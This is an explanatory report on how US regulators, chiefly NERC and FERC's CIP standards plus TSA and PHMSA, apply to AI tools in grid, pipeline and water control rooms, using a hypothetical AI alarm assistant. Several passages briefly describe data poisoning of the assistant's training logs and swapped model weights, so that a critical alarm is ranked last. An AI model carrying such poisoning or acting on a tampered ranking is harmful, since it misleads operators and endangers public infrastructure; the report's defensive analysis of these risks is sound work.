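# What Regulators Require Before AI Tools Enter Grid, Pipeline and Water Operations

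## How AI tools enter control rooms, and who regulates them

A control room is where a utility monitors and controls a physical network, such as power lines and substations, a gas or oil pipeline, or a city's pumps and water treatment works. Operators work in shifts, day and night, watching screens that show readings from sensors across the network. When a reading goes out of range, an alarm appears and an operator decides how to respond, for example by starting a pump, closing a valve, asking a power station for more output or sending out a crew.

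Control room operators make different decisions in each sector. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that carries about 90% of the state's electric load, and its operators must balance supply and demand from moment to moment across roughly 1,250 generating units, according to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Pipeline controllers watch pressure and flow, partly to catch leaks. Water operators choose which pumps to run, how high to fill a tank and how much alum (a chemical that makes dirt clump together and settle) to add at the start of treatment, according to *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* (Rapp, Capener and Sowby, 2023).

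Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control this equipment. Its main part is usually a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which gathers readings and sends commands; 93% of North American water utilities have one. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers carry out fixed instructions at the pump or valve.

OT differs from office computing mainly in the consequences of failure. A crashed or hijacked control system can cut off power or send untreated water to homes. OT equipment also tends to stay in service for decades, and operators can't restart it whenever a patch needs installing. For these reasons utilities have traditionally kept it apart from the office network and the internet. AI makes that separation harder to maintain because models need data from the control system. JPT, an oil and gas trade journal,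 describes every AI system that accesses production data as a new connection between the office and operational networks. It cites a 2025 survey of 375 energy professionals by the risk-management company DNV, in which 57% said their OT defences lagged behind those of their office systems.

An AI tool is software, from load forecasters to chat assistants, whose output comes from a model trained on data. The model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its output. Ordinary control software follows rules that one engineer writes and another can read. Most of the regulatory problems start because a model's weights can't be read this way.

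### Four kinds of tool

Forecasting tools are the furthest from the equipment because they only produce a number, such as tomorrow's demand, that people use for planning. ERCOT uses machine learning to forecast how much energy remains in batteries and how much power large flexible customers will draw. *Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a presentation for Texas RE, the regional body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, includes a small demonstration comparing four basic models trained on ERCOT's load from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 480 megawatts, against peak loads of 70,000 to 85,000 megawatts, although the models had no information about weather or holidays. A bad forecast can leave a grid short of generation, but people usually have hours to notice the error.

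Fault detection is a step closer to operations, since it can send people to a particular piece of equipment or, worse, miss a fault so that nobody is sent. Baltimore Gas and Electric flies drones along its transmission lines and uses computer-vision models to find and label defects in the images. Pipeline operators can use AI in a similar way to find leaks. Pipeline & Gas Journal describes a product from the instrument maker KROHNE that combines AI with live flow measurements to detect and locate them.

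These tools can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often each happens. Dziho also trained a model to identify points on a local distribution network that were likely to have voltage problems. It classified 84% of 45 test points correctly, but it missed five of the 21 that were at risk, nearly a quarter, and raised two false alarms. The data were a single snapshot with artificial voltage thresholds, so the exercise proves little about field performance, but it does illustrate why a buyer would want to ask about both kinds of error.

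Assistants advise a person in words. Dairyland Power Cooperative, which supplies rural electric cooperatives, introduced a private generative AI platform called VoltWrite in March 2025 and now offers it to other cooperatives. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory white paper on power transmission and distribution, describes field inspectors wearing augmented-reality glasses linked to VoltWrite. In that use, the assistant helps crews in the field rather than operators in the control room. ERCOT considers the language models behind such products promising as supporting tools under expert oversight, but the weaknesses it lists include a shortage of training data from the power industry, no built-in safety guardrails and poor adaptation to physical principles.

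The last kind acts on equipment without waiting for a person. Protective relays have long tripped breakers faster than any human could, but they follow fixed settings. Using a trained model for that job is new and rare. *Market Insight*, a report on grid operations from the research firm Verdantix, finds that AI adoption remains limited in real-time autonomous control because of security, regulatory and operational risks. The nearest example is in wastewater, where the equipment maker Xylem reports that a utility with 14 treatment plants has piloted generative AI to optimise its power consumption and chemical dosing, though the software may only recommend a dose for someone to set. Stewart and colleagues would limit automation according to its possible consequences, so a customer's energy report can tolerate a good deal of it, whereas autonomous protection of the grid may need a fallback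 and a manual mode.

### How widely utilities use them

Deloitte surveyed executives at 60 investor-owned US electric utilities in April 2026 and found that all of the utilities were piloting or deploying traditional AI, such as predictive models. The figure was 68% for generative AI and 38% for agentic AI, which plans and carries out tasks with little human direction. Deployment was highest in asset inspection, early fault detection and outage management. In 19 of the 20 uses Deloitte asked about, more utilities had deployed a tool than were still piloting one.

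These figures may not reflect AI use in control rooms. Deloitte's survey covered resilience across the whole company, so a utility in the 38% may be using its agents for office work such as sorting invoices. S&P Global reports that 35% of energy and utility companies call generative AI "fully integrated" across the organisation, against 23% for pattern recognition, which underlies most fault detection. The higher figure for generative AI makes more sense if many respondents were thinking about office software. Consultancies that sell AI services also run many of these surveys.

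Forecasting and equipment monitoring are the most commonly reported operational uses. *AI Breaks Out* (2026), a survey of more than 300 executives worldwide by the consultancy L.E.K., found that 62% of utilities used AI to forecast demand and 53% used it for predictive maintenance and monitoring. L.E.K. describes utilities as cautious about more advanced operational applications.

Pipeline companies are further behind. Thomas Kalb, who directs a pipeline-industry programme at Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, interviewed senior executives for the trade association GPA Midstream and found the sector in "an early exploratory phase", with few large-scale successes and no agreed best practice. He attributes the slow pace to long-lived assets and heavy regulation. L.E.K. reports a similar pattern across oil and gas, with more than half of companies using AI for market-sentiment modelling and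 performance analytics and fewer using it to automate field work.

Estimates of AI adoption vary most for water utilities. Rapp and colleagues found in 2023 that 12 of 49 large US water utilities, or 24%, had used some form of AI. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater*, drawing on about 100 industry professionals in 2026, reports that 2% of utilities use AI at scale. The first figure counts any use and the second only use at scale, so adoption has probably not fallen. Preparation for AI is notably thin in the water sector. The American Water Works Association's *Infrastructure replacement, financing remain top challenges for water industry* (2026) reports that 56% of respondents to its late-2025 survey expected some benefit from generative AI, and 49% had no policy governing its use. Smart Cities Dive reported that nearly a quarter of small systems in the same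 survey said they had little or no ability to carry out cybersecurity practices. In a survey of more than 600 people in the US water industry by the engineering firm Black & Veatch, expertise in data science and AI scored 1.78 on a scale from 0 to 5.

Expertise matters because AI can reach a control room through a routine upgrade of a product the utility already owns, and the vendor may know AI well but little about power systems, or the reverse. Stewart and colleagues distinguish building a tool in-house, buying a model, buying a product that already contains one, and installing field devices with AI inside, such as smart meters. Large utilities can test several products on their own testbeds. Small ones mostly buy, and often lack the bargaining power to ask a supplier for changes.

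### Who regulates the control room

No US federal agency specifically regulates AI in utilities. Each sector has its own regulators, most of which wrote their rules with ordinary software in mind. The last two rows of the table are for comparison.

| Sector | Body | Legal force | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards; the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them | Mandatory, with fines | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid and larger power plants |
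| Pipeline security | Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Mandatory directives | Operators whose pipelines TSA has designated critical |
| Pipeline safety | Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) | Mandatory rules, with inspections | Gas and hazardous-liquid pipeline operators |
| Water, federal | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Mandatory self-assessment; largely voluntary cybersecurity guidance | Community water systems serving more than 3,300 people |
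| Water, state | State drinking-water agencies | Varies; often approval of plans | Water systems in the state |
| Medical devices | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Review before sale for most higher-risk devices | Device makers |
| EU critical infrastructure | European Commission and national authorities | Binding AI law, with duties phased in | Makers and users of AI that the law classes as high-risk |

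In every row for American utilities, the duty falls on the utility. The company that trained the model and the vendor that sold it have only the obligations that the utility negotiated into the contract. The FDA, by contrast, regulates the maker.

The bodies also differ in how they check. The Congressional Research Service reports that PHMSA inspects operators' management systems, procedures and facilities and investigates safety incidents. PHMSA also explains what it expects through orders, guidance manuals and public meetings. FERC can direct NERC to write a new standard. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) refers to FERC directives for standards on how the industry models inverter-based resources (the solar, wind and battery plants that connect to the grid through power electronics) and validates those models. The models are engineering simulations rather than trained models, but the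 directives are a precedent for a regulator demanding evidence that a model matches the equipment it represents.

Most utilities face no AI rules that specific. Stewart and colleagues write that there is "no widespread regulation for use of AI in the electric sector" and doubt that standards can keep up with adoption. Dziho advises fitting AI into the existing NERC framework. Local distribution networks mostly fall outside that framework and under state commissions, and Stewart and colleagues argue that many smaller utilities have moved quickly to cloud services, and probably to AI, because regulators watch them less closely. If they are right, some of the fastest adoption is happening at utilities with the weakest rules and the fewest people to check a vendor's claims.

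### Three questions and one example

To compare the rules, suppose an electric utility buys an AI alarm assistant. During a storm, a line fails and the operator receives several hundred alarms within minutes, nearly all caused by that failure. The assistant groups the alarms, puts the likely cause at the top and suggests an action, such as restoring supply from a neighbouring line. The operator can accept or ignore the suggestion, and the assistant cannot operate equipment itself. A similar product could be used in a pipeline or water control room.

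Three companies are involved in supplying and using the alarm software. A model developer trains a large general-purpose model, one that can be adapted to many tasks. The International Water Association's *GenAI and AgenticAI for Water Utilities* (2025) calls this a foundation model. A vendor builds the alarm software around that model and trains the model further on the utility's own logs of past alarms and the operators' responses. The utility then uses the software, which the vendor updates every month.

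The assistant comes in two versions. Version A runs on the utility's own computers, on site, and the utility's staff install an update that the vendor delivers each month. Version B runs on the vendor's servers. It receives alarms and returns suggestions over a network connection, and the vendor installs the monthly update itself.

A regulator might first ask about a model's provenance, meaning the record of who made it, from which earlier model and components, and whether anyone has altered it since. The utility knows its vendor but may not know which developer's model the vendor's product uses, or whether that developer started from another company's work. With version A, the utility at least has a copy of the weights, while with version B it has only a login.

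Another question is whether anyone can vouch that the training data was accurate, suitable and free from tampering. The assistant was trained on two sets of data. The developer assembled the first, an enormous body of general text that the utility will almost certainly never see. The second is the utility's own logs, which it could in principle check. Even logs that no one has tampered with can mislead, because they record what operators did, including their mistakes. An attacker who could alter the logs might also plant examples that teach the model to rank a particular alarm last, a technique known as data poisoning.

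The remaining question is how the assistant changes after installation. An update channel is any route by which the model or the software around it can change, including changes on the vendor's own servers. A utility may test the assistant thoroughly in January and be running something different by March. A monthly update might add new logs, fix a display bug or replace the underlying model, and these could look identical to the operator. Under version A, someone at the utility has to install each update and can refuse it or test it on old alarms first. Under version B, the vendor can replace the model overnight without changing any files on the utility's computers.

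## Grid: applying existing cybersecurity standards to AI

FERC approved the first eight Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards in January 2008. NERC has revised them many times since, and the versions now in force do not mention AI. Breaking a standard can cost a grid company more than $1 million a day.

Six regional bodies audit grid companies on NERC's behalf, and FERC has led some audits itself each year since fiscal year 2016. Auditors request records, interview the utility's experts, watch them demonstrate procedures and inspect equipment in the field, according to FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), a staff report. The utility has to produce the evidence, even for work it contracts out.

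### The case for leaving the standards alone

The argument that AI needs no separate rule can begin with NERC's definitions. The standards protect what NERC calls Cyber Assets, which are programmable electronic devices, including "the hardware, software, and data in those devices". An AI tool is software and its weights are data, so both come within the standards without an amendment. In a 2026 notice, FERC calls the standards "results-based" and leaves each utility to decide how to comply. For example, a utility must control who can reach a system, whether that system follows hand-written rules or a trained model.

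The standards also grade a system by the harm it could do, which is arguably the right criterion. An alarm filter that an engineer wrote by hand can hide a critical alarm and lead to a blackout, just as a neural network can. A rule for AI alone would cover only the neural network. It would also need a definition of AI, and the vendor of a borderline product, such as a forecaster built on simple regression, would have an incentive to argue that the product fell outside it.

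Attackers are another reason. To poison the utility's alarm logs, someone first has to get at the logs, and to swap the assistant's weights someone has to get at the server or the update. Ordinary security is what stops them. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), a review of whether the standards still suit the grid, found that the strongest protections against nearly every major cyber risk were basic ones, such as keeping an inventory of equipment, controlling access and patching. (The argument is weaker for the developer's general training text, much of which comes from the open web, where anyone can publish.)

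Utilities also already employ people to do this work and answer to auditors for it. A new rule would take years to write, and only the existing rules could be enforced until it took effect. Dziho's advice to fit AI into the NERC framework follows the same reasoning.

Complying with NERC's CIP standards doesn't show that an AI tool gives good answers. NERC wrote them to protect control systems from attack and misuse, and a utility can comply with all of them while running an assistant that ranks alarms badly. How well the standards cover other risks of AI tools depends on the details. The table lists the relevant standards in the order that a utility buying the alarm assistant would encounter them.

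| Standard | Subject | Evidence an auditor would look for |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-002 | Which systems count, and their impact rating | The list of systems and the reasoning behind each rating |
| CIP-013 | Vendor risk | The written plan, and purchase records showing that staff followed it |
| CIP-004 | People's access | Records of training, background checks, authorisation and removal |
| CIP-005 | The network boundary | Network diagrams, and firewall rules with a reason for each |
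| CIP-007 | Patching and system security | Dated reviews of patches, and plans for any not installed |
| CIP-010 | Changes to software and settings | The recorded baseline, change approvals and checks on new software |
| CIP-011 | Protected information | The method for identifying it, and how the utility stores and shares it |

### When the assistant counts as part of the control system

CIP-002 comes first because it determines which of the other CIP standards apply. A device is a BES Cyber Asset if its being "rendered unavailable, degraded, or misused" would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment on which the grid's reliable operation depends. One or more such devices, grouped to do a job, make up a BES Cyber System.

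A utility might reasonably argue that the alarm assistant doesn't meet this test, because if it crashes, the operator loses the grouping and the suggestion but still has the full list of alarms, which is what operators worked from before. That argument is weaker for misuse. An attacker or a faulty update could cause the assistant to rank an overload alarm last and suggest restoring supply through the overloaded line. An operator facing several hundred alarms could accept the suggestion within two or three minutes, and the line could trip soon afterwards. The definition has no exception for cases where a person carries out the suggested action. NERC's guidance published with CIP-002 also lists monitoring and alerting, including control-system alarms, among the services that matter to reliability.

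The utility can't rely on spare equipment either, because the definition disregards redundancy of the affected facilities. It isn't clear whether the raw alarm list counts as such redundancy or shows that nobody depends on the assistant. A cautious utility would probably treat the assistant as a BES Cyber Asset, and an auditor would want a utility that didn't to explain why.

For version A, which runs on the utility's own computers, the answer may not matter much. Utilities draw an Electronic Security Perimeter, a logical border, around the network that serves the control system. Any device on that network that communicates by a routable protocol (the kind internet traffic uses) becomes a Protected Cyber Asset, even if it would fail the 15-minute test by itself. It also takes the highest impact rating of any system inside the perimeter. So if the utility installs version A inside the perimeter,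 most of the CIP requirements apply automatically.

The rating usually depends on the control centre. A centre that serves a reliability coordinator, the body overseeing the grid across a wide region, is high impact. A centre that operates power plants is at least medium impact once their combined capacity reaches 1,500 megawatts within one interconnection, one of the large synchronised grids that make up the North American system. FERC's staff found that some companies had left small generators out of this total. Staff also encountered operators with more than 500 small resources that together exceeded 1,700 megavolt-amperes, a measure of capacity close to megawatts. Adding a few solar farms could therefore subject a company's alarm assistant to many more requirements, even if the assistant itself hasn't changed.

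### Buying the assistant

CIP-013 requires utilities to have a written plan for managing supply-chain risk for high- and medium-impact systems. They must assess the risks of installing a vendor's products and of switching vendors. When buying, they must also address specified topics, including notice of security incidents, disclosure of known vulnerabilities, control of the vendor's remote access and verification that software is authentic.

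A utility could use this plan to ask who made the foundation model inside the assistant, but CIP-013 does not require it to. Under the standard, auditors assess whether the utility followed its own plan, not the terms of the contract or the vendor's performance under it. If the plan calls for a questionnaire and the vendor answers "proprietary" when asked about the model's origin, the utility has probably still complied, provided it considered that answer. In Order No. 912, FERC ordered changes to the supply-chain rules, and NERC has begun to turn the order into a standard.

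A utility may hand a task to a third party, but it "remains solely responsible for compliance". FERC's staff gave examples from 2025 of utilities that neglected this responsibility. One had hired a contractor to make sure its firewall rules were current and necessary, but the contractor didn't do the work and the firewall kept allowing unneeded connections. Another relied on the vendor of its door-access system to test the system every 24 months, and the vendor missed the deadline. In a third case, the contractor scanned for vulnerabilities, reviewed the results and decided which vulnerabilities to fix first, while the utility took no part in the analysis.

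The third example is the most relevant to AI, since few utilities have anyone who could judge a vendor's account of its own model. Staff recommended regular joint reviews and suggested contract terms, monitoring of the third party's activity, and keeping its people, infrastructure and data within the continental United States. These measures are voluntary, and a vendor that rents computing power from a global cloud company may find it difficult to keep its data there.

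### Access and patching

CIP-004 governs the people who can reach a protected system. The utility must train them, confirm their identity, check their criminal history, authorise access according to need, and remove it promptly when they leave. The vendor's technicians go through the same process if they connect to version A to fix a fault.

The assistant itself fits less neatly, because training and background checks make no sense for software. It would read alarms through a service account, which is a login belonging to a program, and the utility can record who is responsible for that account and what it may read. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities on CIP, raises the question of where an AI agent might inherit a user's privileges or gain more. The alarm assistant can't operate equipment, so the danger is small until a vendor adds that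 feature.

CIP-005 is a better match. It allows traffic to cross the security perimeter only at controlled points. The utility must give a reason for each permission it grants and "deny all other access by default". It must also be able to see when a vendor has a remote session open and shut it off. Version A needs to receive alarms and send suggestions to the operator's screen, and both can happen inside the perimeter. The utility can block everything else, which would stop the assistant from sending logs to the vendor or fetching new weights.

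Utilities will also have to monitor network traffic inside the perimeter. FERC approved the latest version of that requirement, CIP-015-2, on August 10, 2026, according to Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*, and compliance comes in phases. This monitoring could reveal that the assistant had contacted a device for the first time, but not that its suggestions had got worse.

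CIP-007's patching deadlines are meant to speed up security fixes, but they could also push an untested model into the control room. A utility must look for new security patches at least every 35 days. Within another 35 days, it must install each one that applies or write a dated plan for limiting the risk without it. An update that only retrains the assistant on last month's logs is not a security patch, so CIP-007 sets no deadline for it and requires no review. But vendors often bundle changes. If one package closes a security hole and also replaces the underlying model, the deadline applies to the whole package, and a utility that wants three months to test the new model on old alarms has to write a mitigation plan.

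The same standard requires defences against malicious code. Antivirus tools scan for malicious programs, but a poisoned model can be a file of ordinary numbers with no such program in it, so a clean scan is little evidence that the model is sound.

### The recorded baseline and the source check

CIP-010 comes closest to covering the assistant's monthly updates. For each high- or medium-impact system, the utility records a baseline of the operating system, applications, custom software, network ports and security patches. Someone must authorise and document any change that departs from it. With version A, a utility employee must therefore approve each of the vendor's update packages, at least if the package changes something in the baseline.

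The baseline has no entry for a model. If the vendor delivers new weights inside a numbered software release, the version number changes and the update goes through the usual approval. If the weights arrive as a separate data file, the utility might record them as custom software or not record them at all. Ampyx Cyber warns that a vendor's model update can leave the baseline unchanged.

Where the change process does apply, the utility must test changes to high-impact systems before making them, when technically feasible, either in a test environment or in a way that limits the danger to live operations. The test checks that the security controls required by CIP-005 and CIP-007 still work. An update that makes the assistant worse at finding the cause of a line failure would pass if the firewall rules and logging still worked. Many utilities surely test more than this, but an auditor would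 have no basis in CIP-010 for penalising one that didn't.

Just before installation, the utility must "verify the identity of the software source" and "the integrity of the software obtained from the software source". In practice, staff check a digital signature, or they compute a hash (a short string that changes if anyone alters the file) and compare it with the one the vendor publishes. Auditors look for a record that a person or an automatic process did this before the change.

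The check applies only "when the method to do so is available" from the source, so a utility need not perform it if the vendor publishes no signatures or hashes. It also covers only operating systems, commercial or open-source applications and patches, not custom software. A model that the vendor has trained further on one utility's alarm logs might well count as custom, so the file most specific to that utility, and perhaps the most tempting one to tamper with, could escape the check.

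Even a successful check goes back only one step, to the source, which for the alarm assistant is the vendor. A valid signature shows that the package came from the vendor and that nobody altered it on the way. The signature would still be valid if the vendor had built its product on a tampered model.

### Why version B is hard to reconcile with the standards

Version B runs on the vendor's servers, and the vendor updates it without involving the utility. FERC staff write that the current CIP standards "simply do not contemplate" cloud services, because NERC wrote the early versions when utilities kept their computers on their own premises.

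If the utility decides that version B is part of a medium-impact BES Cyber System, it needs evidence that only other companies hold. CIP-004 would require it to show background checks and training for the people who run the servers, who work for the vendor or its cloud provider. CIP-005 would require it to place the system inside its own perimeter, though the computers are in someone else's data centre. CIP-010 would require a baseline, but cloud providers often hide the details of their hardware and system settings for commercial reasons. Staff also think it "extremely difficult" in most cloud environments to verify the source and integrity of software.

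Utilities must complete a vulnerability assessment at least every 15 months. Staff doubt that a cloud provider would let a customer probe its systems. The rule also allows a paper assessment, but that would depend on whatever documents the provider was willing to share. Staff conclude that utilities using the cloud for these functions are currently unlikely to be able to demonstrate compliance.

Audits in fiscal year 2025 found two such cases. One utility rented a cloud service to run its door-control system, and another used a cloud service to verify the identity of people logging in to equipment inside the perimeter. Neither had a written agreement on who was responsible for which controls, and neither could show that it met CIP-004 and CIP-010. Staff also met vendors who had advertised their cloud services as CIP compliant when the services met only one of the standards. These weren't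 AI tools, and two cases can't show how common the problem is, but an alarm assistant that advises operators during a storm would raise the same difficulties with more at stake.

CIP-011 requires a utility to identify and protect BES Cyber System Information, which is information that someone could use to gain unauthorised access to a system or threaten its security. A device name alone doesn't count, but months of alarm logs might if they show how a substation's protection is arranged or which systems send no alarm when they fail. A utility may keep protected information in the cloud, and NERC has endorsed guidance on how to do it. FERC's staff found that utilities generally had suitable policies and controls for this.

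A utility may be able to use version B by concluding that the assistant only advises, that the operator has the raw alarms anyway, and that the assistant therefore does not meet the 15-minute test. The utility then leaves the assistant outside the perimeter and sends it a copy of the alarms. Most of the requirements no longer apply, and the utility mainly has to protect the information. The same product can be nearly impossible or fairly easy to run compliantly, depending on how the utility classifies it. The utility makes that decision first, and although an auditor may later disagree, the utility has an incentive to describe the tool as less important than the vendor does in its marketing.

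NERC's Project 2023-09 is meant to write rules for third-party cloud services, and in January 2026 NERC's roadmap recommended raising its priority from medium to high. According to the roadmap, utilities are adopting cloud systems mostly in areas such as data analysis, AI, security tools and distribution networks. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), a law firm's commentary from April, describes a proposed "100-series" of CIP standards that would run alongside the current ones and give companies using cloud and third-party systems more flexibility. NERC was still exploring the idea at that point.

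A parallel set of rules could suit version B better than extending the existing baseline to servers that the utility can't see. It would also rely more on contracts and vendor assurances, so its value would depend on who checks those assurances.

In March, FERC (2026) approved revised standards for virtualization, the practice of running several simulated computers on one physical machine. The revisions mainly help version A, which a utility would probably install as one virtual machine on a shared server. NERC is handling cloud services in a separate project. Its 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations excludes both the cloud and the supply chain from its scope.

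### What FERC's auditors saw in 2026

FERC staff published a report on October 13, 2026 that addressed AI tools directly. One of its three lessons concerns access to protected systems and information through what staff call "super intelligence" tools. The examples are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*.

FERC staff found AI tools increasingly embedded in "CIP-networked environments", a term FERC (2025) used in a rule on monitoring the networks of high-impact systems and of medium-impact systems with outside connections. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, staff judged that utilities generally had the tools under control but managed the tools' access differently.

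They applied three parts of CIP-004-7, the current version of the access standard. Requirement R4 covers authorising and reviewing access to systems, R5 covers removing it, and R6 covers access to protected information. If an engineer with permission to read network diagrams connects a chat assistant to the shared folder that holds them, the utility would need to decide under R6 whether the assistant, and anyone at its supplier who could see what it reads, has also been given access, and if so on whose authority. When the engineer leaves, R5 requires the utility to remove that person's access, and a connection set up in the engineer's name is easy to overlook. An auditor would ask for the authorisation, the periodic reviews and the date of removal.

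In the rest of the report, staff offered considerations under CIP-005, CIP-007, CIP-011 and CIP-013, and recommended some practices that the standards don't require. The report created no new standard, and staff reports of this kind don't bind the commissioners. These reports cover several companies whose identities are confidential, so "increasingly" is not quantified.

These findings support the claim that auditors can deal with AI under existing rules. The auditors needed no definition of AI and no new powers, and they appear to have started addressing it within a few years of chat assistants reaching utilities. But R4 to R6 cover who and what can access a system, so an assistant with fully documented access could still use a model of unknown origin. Ampyx Cyber adds that approval assumes a tool will stay roughly the same until its next review, which is seldom true of AI products.

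Auditors are likely to return to protected information. NERC's 2027 compliance monitoring plan groups it with the aggregation of control over many power plants under one security heading, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan*.

### What falls outside the standards

NERC's roadmap reports that most of the technology used to generate, transmit and balance power is not in medium- or high-impact systems, so the full set of CIP requirements doesn't apply to it. The share with the stronger protections keeps shrinking, in large part because many new wind, solar and battery plants are individually too small to rate above low impact. Perhaps nearly all new generation can also be reached remotely, often by outside companies that NERC doesn't register.

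Low-impact systems need a shorter security plan under CIP-003. In the same month as the virtualization order, FERC approved a revised version, CIP-003-11, which adds controls to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious communications. NERC designed these additions to limit coordinated attacks on many small sites. Low-impact systems still don't need the CIP-010 baseline, the source check or the CIP-013 plan, so a solar company that installed the alarm assistant in a low-impact control centre would not have to record which version it was running or confirm where an update came from.

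The rating system also works poorly for risks spread across many small companies. In the 2026 audits, staff found affiliates and contractors controlling several companies' power plants from a single point. Together the plants met the medium-impact criteria, but each company had misapplied the standards and rated its own systems as low. An AI vendor could create a similar concentration without breaking any rule. If 40 small operators used the same alarm assistant and each kept control of its own plants, nobody would add their megawatts together, even though one bad update could mislead all 40 at once.

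The Federal Power Act excludes local distribution, the lower-voltage network that delivers power to homes, from the grid over which FERC and NERC set reliability standards, and leaves it largely to the states. New York has begun by ordering 12 electric, gas and water utilities to report every use of AI in their operations by November 16, 2026, and to disclose how they govern it, according to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*. Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* that regulators there worry that growing reliance on AI creates new risks for critical infrastructure. The inventory will show regulators which tools are in use, but it does not require those tools to be secure or accurate.

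Many forecasting tools are out of scope for a different reason, because a forecast of tomorrow's demand can't harm the grid within 15 minutes. The exclusion seems sensible for a single bad forecast, but less so for a model that is slightly wrong every day and leaves a grid with too little reserve for months. Forecasts closer to real time are harder to classify. ERCOT sends instructions to power plants every five minutes, so a tool that fed a bad number into the calculation behind those instructions could meet the 15-minute test. As with the alarm assistant, scope depends on how operators use the output, so the same software could be covered at one utility and not at another.

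### Rules on data and analysis in real time

Outside CIP, two NERC operating standards, TOP-010 and IRO-018, address the quality of the information operators see. They are the closest thing the grid has to a rule about whether a tool works. TOP-010 covers companies that operate transmission lines or balance supply and demand, and IRO-018 covers reliability coordinators.

Under both standards, the company needs a procedure for judging the quality of the real-time data it uses to monitor the grid. It must show operators when the data are poor and follow up with whoever supplied them. Transmission operators and reliability coordinators must do the same for the quality of the analysis behind their real-time assessments, the regular checks on whether the grid could withstand the loss of a line or power plant. A trained model that took over part of that analysis would come under this performance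 requirement whether or not it was called AI, and the company would need criteria for deciding whether the model's output was good enough to use.

These requirements are also narrow. The company writes its own criteria, and the standards set no minimum accuracy. The data rule covers live readings from the grid but not the years of logs a vendor used to train a model. The rule on analysis probably wouldn't cover an assistant that only explains alarms and plays no part in the real-time assessments.

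The same two standards require that operators be notified when their alarm processor fails. The background is the blackout of August 2003, when the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working and the operators didn't realise that they were no longer getting alarms. If a utility routed its alarms through the AI assistant, a crash would have to trigger the notice. It is much less clear that the assistant would count as having failed if it kept running but put the crucial alarm at the bottom of the list. The requirement is meant to catch alarms that stop arriving, and a plausible but wrong ranking may be harder for an operator to notice.

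The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US nuclear plants, has tested more systematically whether existing rules are enough. In 2024 its contractor, the Southwest Research Institute, reviewed the Commission's regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways of meeting its rules, for places where they would be inadequate if a plant used AI. It found most of the guides adequate. The gaps tended to appear where a guide assumed that a person would carry out an action, or where a testing programme did not account for AI.

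This is encouraging for people who want to keep technology-neutral rules and repair them where necessary, but it doesn't transfer directly to the grid. Many nuclear guides concern whether equipment will perform its safety function, so the reviewers could ask whether the prescribed tests would also catch a bad model. The CIP standards contain very few performance tests for a similar review to examine.

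## Pipelines: security plans written by the operator and approved by the regulator

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, also regulates pipeline security. It mostly sets the results operators must achieve, whereas NERC's standards specify many details for the whole grid, such as the 35-day limits for security patches. Each operator that TSA has designated as critical writes a plan for achieving those results. TSA approves the plan, and its inspectors then check whether the operator is following it. PHMSA separately regulates safety in pipeline control rooms through rules on alarms, displays and training.

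### The case for letting operators choose the means

Pipelines differ too much for one set of rules to suit them all easily. One company may run a gas line with compressor stations and decades-old control equipment, while another runs fuel pipelines on modern systems. A measure that protects one could endanger the other. Multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of a password) makes sense on most computers, but it is dangerous if it keeps a controller from logging in while pressure is rising. TSA's *SD Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024) lets an operator leave it off control-room workstations if the operator specifies what protects them instead.

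Rules that require a result also go out of date more slowly than rules that prescribe a method. TSA requires operators to design their networks so that an office-side breach doesn't disrupt the pipeline. That goal made sense before anyone sold AI alarm assistants, and it still does, without TSA having to define AI. But NERC's more detailed controls fit cloud services poorly.

Flexible rules can be hard to enforce because a company and an inspector may disagree about what counts as adequate. Prior approval is meant to solve this. In a statement to the White House budget office, TSA (2026) argues that the approved plan gives both sides an agreed standard for inspections, "removing subjectivity from the process". If an operator's plan promises monthly reviews of vendors' access and the operator doesn't do them, the inspector can cite the plan without deciding whether monthly was the right interval.

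This approach depends on reviewers who can recognise a weak plan. TSA budgets 32 staff hours to review each operator's implementation plan and 48 for each inspection. That may be enough to assess firewalls and passwords, which reviewers see in every plan, but it seems too little time to judge a vendor's account of a trained model.

### From Colonial Pipeline to the present directives

Before 2021, TSA's cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines were voluntary. TSA didn't track who followed them, and critics called them unenforceable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). TSA staff also visited about 21 companies a year, on a voluntary basis, to discuss security planning and work through 150 questions.

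In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attack led to a week-long shutdown of 5,500 miles of pipeline. TSA's *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024) attributes the loss of fuel supplies to the steps taken to protect the operational system. Attackers could therefore stop the fuel without taking over the pumps, which helps explain why TSA's requirements concentrate on the connection between office and operational networks.

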